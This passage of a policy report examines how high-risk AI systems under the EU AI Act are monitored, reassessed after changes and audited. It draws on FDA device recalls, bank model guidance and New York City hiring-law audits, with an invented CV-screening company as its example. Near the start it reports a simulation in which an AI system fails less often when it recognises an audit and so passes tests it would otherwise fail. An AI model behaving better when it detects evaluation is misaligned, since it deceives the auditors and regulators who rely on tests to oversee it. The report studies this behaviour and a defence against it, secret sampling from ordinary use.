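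A provider could cheat by declaring a test mix made up mostly of applications that its system handles well, such as tidy CVs for office jobs. deVadoss simulated 500 deployments, 421 of which had a true failure rate above the permitted 5%. When the provider tilted the mix towards easy cases, these 421 systems passed 46% of the time, compared with 0.2% for an honest mix. The proposed remedy is a penalty that grows with the gap between the declared mix and the cases that the system meets in use.

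Another problem is that some AI systems may behave better when they recognise a test. In a second simulation, a system with a true failure rate of 6% failed 60% less often whenever it recognised an audit. It passed 74% of the time if it recognised every audit case, but 0.2% of the time if the auditor secretly chose cases from ordinary use.

There are good objections to making such claims a legal requirement. An overall error rate can hide discrimination, as the maternity-leave rejections showed. The company could make a separate claim for each group, but that is expensive for small companies. deVadoss calculates that a guarantee for a group that makes up 2% of cases takes 15,600 audited cases, because a random sample that large contains only about 312 members of the group. Since one applicant in five is qualified, the company would have to review 78,000 CVs, which takes 3,900 hours at three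 minutes each. If it could select members of the minority directly, it would need only about 1,560 CVs and 78 hours, but it would have to process data on ethnicity.

The method also requires someone independent to judge which outcomes were failures. deVadoss concedes that the method has no defence against a provider that controls those judgements, and the provider normally does so under internal control. All the evidence for the proposal comes from simulations.

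Updates are a further difficulty because the claim covers one exact configuration, so deVadoss would count any change to it as a substantial modification. A company that releases an update every two weeks would need 26 assessments a year. Repeated testing also gives unacceptable versions more chances to pass by luck. At least one passed in 23% of simulated sequences of 24 assessments, each with the usual error allowance. CERRE warns against such a broad reading of substantial modification because it would discourage providers from improving their systems.

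Finally, a strict expiry date could harm the people it is meant to protect. If the company's claim lapsed because a review was late, employers would fall back on recruiters, who wrongly reject 12% of qualified applicants in the earlier example. Another 400 qualified applicants would then be wrongly rejected each month. deVadoss recognises this problem and wants authorities to consider the harm caused by the fallback as well as the system's failures.

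The proposal is not ready to become law, but the CV-screening company can adopt its useful part now. It can record, alongside its declaration, the measured error rate, the sample, the confidence level and a deadline for repeating the measurement. If the company misses the deadline, the head of compliance orders a new review while the system stays in use.

### When a change is a substantial modification

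The definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) covers unforeseen changes that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. After such a change, the provider must carry out a new assessment, even if only existing customers will use the changed system.

It is unclear whether a change that improves compliance also "affects" it. The definition of substantial modification draws on the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules. As CERRE explains, the Blue Guide treats a modified product as new if its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way not foreseen in the first risk assessment, and the hazard is of a different kind or the risk has increased. By that test, a change that only reduces risk is not substantial. This is the better reading, because the alternative would penalise providers for making their systems safer.

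The Blue Guide also does not require the provider to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. If the CV-screening company replaced its scoring model, it would have to test accuracy and bias again, but it could probably keep its evidence on how it stores logs.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant and include the relevant test reports.

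The company's system does not learn in use, so this rule does not literally apply to it. But the general definition excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, and the list of required documentation mentions predetermined changes without limiting them to learning systems. The company can therefore write a change plan too.

Under Annex VII, the notified body decides whether a change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate, whereas under internal control the provider decides and an authority may disagree later. The IPEX list includes Commission guidelines on substantial modification, but until these are published the provider has to rely on its own written reasons.

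Stable accuracy does not show that a system is still the same one. Ferrario imagines an emergency department whose AI system assigns patients high or low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes. Accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists it is the same system, but clinicians notice that the explanations have become useless. Ferrario concludes that it is no longer the same system unless the provider planned for such changes. If the engineers' changes were substantial in themselves, the hospital would become a provider, with all of a provider's duties.

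### Four changes to a recruitment tool

CERRE applies the definition to a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds an analysis of video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification. It then describes four smaller changes without saying whether they are substantial modifications too. The most likely answers seem to be these.

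| Change | Likely answer | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the last 12 months of applications | Not substantial | Results for any group fall outside the assessed limits |
| A lower shortlist cut-off | Not substantial | The cut-off is outside the range that the provider tested |
| Use for all the retailer's jobs | Substantial | The original assessment already covered those jobs |
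| A new underlying language model | Substantial if it clearly changes accuracy | A change plan covers it, and the new model passes the planned tests |

Retraining on similar data is routine maintenance, but it can still affect compliance. Suppose it lowers the rate of wrong rejections from 8% to 7.5% overall but raises it from 8% to 12% for applicants over 50. The system may now discriminate by age, even though its average has improved. The provider cannot know this without comparing error rates across groups after each retraining.

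A lower cut-off usually reduces wrong rejections. A provider that offers a control for moving the cut-off has evidently foreseen that employers will use it. In CERRE's example, the retailer also adjusts the scoring weights, which is riskier because new weights can introduce bias. A provider cannot test every combination of weights, so it should restrict the settings to ranges it has tested.

CERRE finds the threshold unclear when a company extends a system within a single use listed in Annex III, as the retailer does by ranking applicants for all its jobs. But the Act defines intended purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use that the provider states in its instructions and sales materials. A tool assessed for shop assistants therefore has a new purpose when it ranks accountants, and nobody has tested how well it ranks them. The retailer would become the provider because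 it made this change. The vendor could have prevented this by assessing the tool for all occupations at the start. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, since a broader first assessment costs more but makes later ones less likely.

A new language model changes the part of the system that reads and judges the CVs. Even if average accuracy improves, the new model may make different mistakes, as the invented company found in March 2028. Without a plan, the provider should assume it needs a new assessment unless tests show that the results have hardly changed.

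Small changes can also add up. Suppose six updates each raise the rate of wrong rejections by 0.3 percentage points. None looks substantial on its own, but together they raise the rate from 8% to 9.8%. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, but suggests checking periodically whether a series of updates has become substantial. CERRE's members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the project, would benefit from a narrow definition of "substantial". The periodic check is still sensible, and the company can do it with little extra work by comparing each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally assessed.

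Some changes matter to users even though they require no new assessment. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes how expert users may be unable to explain why a system gives a different answer to the same input after an update. A recruiter who has learned that the system undervalues part-time work may keep correcting for this after an update fixes the fault. Ferrario and Hatherley propose informing users only when a change crosses a threshold, because notices about every update would overwhelm them. The CV-screening company could inform employers whenever an update changes the result for more than 40 of its 2,000 test CVs (2%).

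### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices that contain AI. In the framework that Ferrario and Hatherley summarise, the two main parts of a predetermined change control plan set out which changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will make and control them so that the device remains safe and effective. The manufacturer also monitors the device in use and maintains a quality system.

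For example, the maker of a skin-cancer detector might plan to retrain it every year on new images from the same types of camera. The protocol could require each new version to find at least as many cancers as the old one in a set of images that the developers have never seen. Support for a new type of camera would be outside the plan.

The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before it authorises the device, whereas under internal control no outsider has to approve the CV-screening company's plan. The company could therefore be tempted to cover every future change with a sentence such as "we may replace the language model when necessary". That would be unlikely to satisfy the AI Act, which requires a detailed description of both the changes and the means of keeping the system compliant, but an authority might not read the sentence until something had gone wrong. A European plan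 has to protect fundamental rights as well as safety, so it also needs limits for different groups of people.

### Whether the bias repair requires a new assessment

The company does not need a new assessment for the repair of March 2028, because the repair restored the baseline by returning to the language model that the original assessment covered. The new daily test with paired CVs changes the monitoring, not the AI system, so the company only has to update its documentation and procedures.

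The supplier's change on 1 March, by contrast, was unplanned and made the system discriminate, so it clearly affected compliance. A change can meet the definition even if the provider did not make it or know about it. From 1 to 17 March, employers were therefore probably using a substantially modified system that nobody had assessed. Read literally, the Act might also make the supplier the provider of that version, because a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's role. That would be strange, since the supplier changed a general-purpose model and may not have known about the screening system. The company that sells the system under its own name should assume that it is still responsible.

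The decision is harder if the supplier announces that it will retire the old model in September 2028. The company then has to adopt the new one, and it removes school names from CVs before scoring so that the same bias cannot recur. If it has no change plan, it should carry out a new assessment. It could argue that the system still complies without the school names, but proving this would mean repeating the accuracy and bias tests, which are most of the work in a new assessment.

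A plan written before the first sale could have avoided this. It might have looked as follows.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | A newer language model from the same supplier; removal of information from CVs before scoring |
| Excluded changes | New uses, new countries, new types of data such as video |
| Accuracy test | At most 84 wrong rejections among 1,000 qualified applicants |
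| Bias tests | Paired CVs that differ in name, diploma, school or parental leave; error rates by sex and age |
| Release | Four employers for one month, then the rest |
| Return to the old version | Within one day of a confirmed alarm |
| Failure of any test | No release under the plan |

With this plan, the September change would have been foreseen in the initial assessment. If the new model passed every test, the company could release it without a new assessment and add the results to the technical documentation. If the model failed the bias tests, the company would have to correct it and test it again, or find another model and have that assessed.

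The plan would not have excused the change on 1 March, because the company had tested nothing before employers began to use the new model. It might not have prevented the bias either. The company learned only in March that schools mattered, so a plan written in 2027 might well have left them out of the paired CVs. The model could then have passed every test and still discriminated. The company could not then rely on the plan, because a plan covers only changes that keep the system compliant.

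The company may add the school test to its plan later, because a stricter test does not permit any new changes. It cannot add more permitted changes later, because the initial assessment did not cover them. If it had no plan in 2027, it can write one for the new assessment in September 2028, so that the next change of model does not require another assessment.

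## What experience shows about programmes of this kind

No provider has yet had to run a programme like the CV-screening company's under the AI Act, because the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. The closest evidence comes from the United States. Medical device manufacturers there have long had to report accidents to the FDA, bank regulators have advised banks to monitor their models since 2011, and New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023.

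### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked up 950 AI-enabled devices in the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these recalls. In the United States, a recall can be a repair, such as a software fix, as well as the removal of a product.

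Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) began within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the rate for all devices that the FDA cleared by the same route. The other 57% came later. The pattern is similar by device. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so nearly three in five of the devices recalled within five years were not recalled in the first year. A manufacturer that monitored its product closely for only the first 12 months would have stopped too early in most of these cases.

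These figures do not show what share of all faults surface only after release, because a recall database leaves out the faults that manufacturers found in testing before release. It also leaves out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices from the FDA's list until August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. The two samples overlap heavily, so the second study does not independently confirm the first.

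In both studies, devices with weak evidence before release were recalled more often. In the first, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. In the second, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical study and 2.6% of those that had one. Much of that difference disappeared once Ren and colleagues allowed for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimate a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlap widely. Better testing plausibly prevents recalls, but the difference may also arise because careful manufacturers both test more and build better devices.

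Among the 43 recalled devices, the most frequently reported problems concerned how people used the device (12 devices), followed by software faults (11) and wrong or unexpected output (10). A programme that monitors only the model's accuracy would miss the problems of use.

The recall rates are weak evidence about recruitment software. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but 2.1% of standalone software, so some of the recalls probably had nothing to do with AI. The studies also contain very little about bias. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* analysed the same 43 recalls and found that only 13 of the recalled devices had a reported clinical study. One of those studies gave information by sex and two by age.

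### What accident reports leave out

American medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a set of 823 AI-enabled devices.

Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98%, but by their own table four devices could account for at most 82%. Either way, most devices had no reports. These counts don't show that the two products are dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used each device, and the two manufacturers may just have been more conscientious about reporting. An authority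 that ranked companies by their number of reports could punish those that report honestly.

Many reports lacked basic facts. None gave the location of the event, 32% gave no date, and 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Two reports were classified as deaths, but in both cases the patient's family did not attribute the death to the device. In another case, the manufacturer reported an injury, but a heart analysis had missed the patient's disease because an analyst made a mistake.

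The main problem is that some faults are invisible in any single case, and more complete forms would not solve it. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. No individual prediction is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Only the results for the whole group show that the device greatly overstates the risk. Drift and differences between groups of patients are equally hard to see in individual reports, and the FDA's system has no category for them.

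Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on performance and on changes in training data or conditions of use. Article 72 of the AI Act already obliges providers to collect comparable data, but not to send them routinely to an authority. The American experience supports having both Article 72 and Article 73, since a provider that relied only on incident reports under Article 73 would miss faults of this kind.

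Public reports often gave no visible warning of faults, even those serious enough to cause a recall. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's reports and the safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries, and found nothing about 22 of the 43 recalled devices, though some reports may exist under names that the search did not match. Reports on the other 21 devices were not necessarily warnings, because they may have appeared after the recall, and a European safety notice may even announce the same repair as the recall.

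The comparison with medical devices is strongest for the AI Act's product route, where the same kinds of manufacturer will have to look for the same kinds of harm. It is weaker for recruitment, because a wrongly rejected applicant has no physical sign of the error, whereas a patient whose glucose reading is wrong may feel ill and complain.

### Model monitoring in American banks

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to, detect fraud and estimate their own losses. In 2011 American regulators issued guidance that treated model checking as ongoing work with three parts: examining whether the model's design made sense, comparing its predictions with what happened, and monitoring whether it still suited current conditions. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced that guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which kept the three parts.

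Suppose a credit model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default, and 5% do. Comparing predictions with outcomes, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis, would reveal the error after the loans went bad. Ongoing monitoring might have revealed the cause sooner, for example that the bank had started lending in a new region. If the gap stays above the bank's own thresholds, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

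The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, the independence to be objective, and the influence to get it changed. The head of compliance in the invented company needs all three. Banks are also expected to check models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code. The CV-screening company is in the same position with its language-model supplier.

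In some respects the guidance is much weaker than the AI Act. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors will, however, criticise poor risk management if it is linked to unsafe practices or breaches of law (KPMG, 2026). The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, with suitable controls, whereas the AI Act makes no exception to conformity assessment for commercial urgency.

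The overhauled model risk management guidance for banks also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, so it would not cover the language model inside the CV-screening system. The regulators plan to ask for information about such models. They have withdrawn several older documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

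There is little public evidence of how well these programmes have worked. The Federal Reserve attributes the revision to 15 years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, but the guidance gives no figures on how many models failed their checks or how long the faults had lasted. Examiners' findings about individual banks are normally confidential. The guidance describes a comprehensive inventory of models as common industry practice, which suggests that large institutions can keep up this kind of routine, though it doesn't show that the routine catches most faults.

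The comparison is also limited because the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A bank can therefore follow the guidance closely without checking whether its model rejected good applicants.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest precedent in subject matter. Employers in the city that use an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

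For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

Nobody outside the companies can know whether 95% of employers broke the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore have the same software but only one need an audit, depending on how they use it. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

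Wright and colleagues recommend that such a law cover systems based on their purpose rather than on how much weight an employer gives them. The AI Act largely does this, so the hypothetical system is high-risk regardless of how much attention recruiters pay to its scores.

In the audits that employers did publish, only nine of 386 selection-rate ratios were below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fail that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Withholding a poor result is understandable because, although the law sets no minimum ratio, the result could help someone sue the employer.

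A later and larger collection of audits gives a less favourable picture. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116 in 44 reports, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because an audit with 20 ratios counts towards the 53% even if only one is below 0.8.

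More seriously, 83% of the audits lacked information on sex or ethnicity for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all these applicants belonged to the group being compared, and 28% if they resembled the other applicants. A few audits did not use real applicants. Some of these assigned random scores to invented candidates, so they could not show how the tool treats anyone. The law also allows employers to pool data, so an employer can publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants.

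The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection depended on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. Its staff had checked 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

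The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, because it has more money and staff under a new commissioner. There is no evidence yet that this has changed how employers comply with Local Law 144.

The AI Act puts the main duties on the provider rather than the employer. But it does not require providers to publish their monitoring results, so European researchers may find it even harder than New York's students did to learn whether a programme exists.

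### Which features went with problems being found

None of these studies compared similar regimes with and without a particular safeguard. They can show which features were present when someone found a problem, but not how much each feature contributed to finding it.

The evidence is most direct for independent checks, because the comptroller's auditors and the city's staff looked at the same 32 documents. The auditors may have been stricter about what counts as a problem, but it is hard to explain a difference of 17 to one by strictness alone. But independence was not enough by itself. The auditors employers hired were also independent, yet many worked with incomplete data.

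Outside researchers also found problems when they had access to data. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency in which researchers could follow jobseekers through the whole process. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But at the shortlisting stage, the researchers found a ratio of 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.76 for full-time jobs. They also found pay gaps within 15 of 20 sectors. University researchers similarly discovered the weakness of the Epic sepsis model in their own hospital's records. These examples are somewhat selective, since researchers who are given access and find nothing are less likely to attract attention.

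Mandatory reporting brought the FDA far more information than New York obtained from employers who could decide that the law did not apply to them, but half of the recalled devices had no matched report. The American reporting duty is broader than the European one. Of the 943 device reports, 857 concerned malfunctions rather than injuries or deaths. Most of these malfunctions would probably fall outside Article 73, which requires actual harm, so there is some empirical support for the criticism that its threshold excludes near misses.

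The case for giving someone the authority to stop a system rests on inference, because no study measured whether companies with such a person found or ended faults sooner. Finding a fault does not guarantee that it will be repaired. When Lee and colleagues finished their study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. In New York, even a very poor audit result did not oblige an employer to stop using its tool. Someone with the authority to stop a system could plausibly have shortened some of the recalls, but a recall may also stay open because hospitals are slow to install a correction.

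### What a programme costs

All estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act are projections. The best-known ones date from 2021, three years before the Act became law, and come from the European Commission's proposal and a supporting study by three consultancies and research institutes. One of the three, the Brussels think tank CEPS (2021), later published a clarification. More recent figures come from the price list of a certification company, BSI (2025), and from an opinion piece, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

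| Item | Estimate | Assumption or source |
|---|---|---|
| New quality management system | €193,000 to €330,000, then €71,400 a year | The company has no such system (CEPS) |
| Meeting the requirements for one system | €6,000 to €7,000 | An average system costs €170,000 to develop (Commission proposal) |
| Verifying one system | €3,000 to €7,500 | The same average system (Commission proposal) |
| Outside assessment of one system | €16,800 to €23,000 | 10% to 14% of development costs (2021 study) |
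| An outside assessor's time | €545 an hour | 2025 prices (BSI) |
| Total for a manufacturer with 50 workers | €320,000 to €600,000, then up to €150,000 a year | Its product contains high-risk AI (The Parliament Magazine) |

Cost estimates for a single system vary widely. The supporting study put compliance at 17% of AI investment costs, according to DataGuidance's summary, *EU*. For a system that costs €170,000, that is about €29,000, more than four times the Commission's figure for meeting the requirements. The difference probably depends on how much of the work a careful company would do anyway. The estimate for an outside assessment also looks low today, since it would cover only 31 to 42 hours at BSI's hourly rate. The CV-screening company avoids that cost because it is allowed to assess itself.

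The quality management system is the largest compliance cost, but the Commission left it out of its estimate. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff argued including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, did include it. His centre warned that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000, roughly the upper estimate for setting up a quality management system and maintaining it for a year.

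### Whether small firms bear the heaviest burden

The argument that quality management requirements burden small companies more than large ones rests on fixed costs. By CEPS's estimates, a company with annual revenue of €1.5 million would spend 13% to 22% of it on a new quality management system. For a company with a hundred times the revenue, the same sum would be about 0.1% to 0.2%. The larger company can also spread the cost over several products.

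Monitoring has a fixed cost too, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size and not on the number of customers. The CV-screening company spends about 128 hours a month re-reviewing applications under its plan. At an assumed €40 an hour, that is about €61,000 a year, or 10 cents per application. A competitor with a fifth of the applications would need about as many reviews to estimate its error rate equally well, so it would pay 51 cents per application. For both companies, this activity would use most of the €71,400 that CEPS allows for maintaining the entire quality management system, so the CEPS estimate may be too low for a programme that does its own sampling.

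CEPS replies that the warnings about small firms are exaggerated, because a company bears the full cost only if it starts with no quality management system, pays less for each further product, and needs no such system if none of its products are high-risk. A paper on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform adds that small firms could save a great deal by sharing technical, legal and management services through publicly supported testing facilities and innovation hubs. A provider with fewer applicants also exposes fewer people to error, so it can argue that a less precise sample is proportionate.

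These replies are convincing for a medical device maker, which already has a quality system, but less so for a young recruitment software company that has never needed one. An existing system may also save less than the Commission assumed in 2021, because the Commission later concluded that the international standard for AI management systems did not meet the requirements of Article 17. The burden therefore seems to fall most heavily on a narrower group than the warnings suggest, namely small firms that sell a high-risk system, have no quality management system yet, and have only one product to pay for it.
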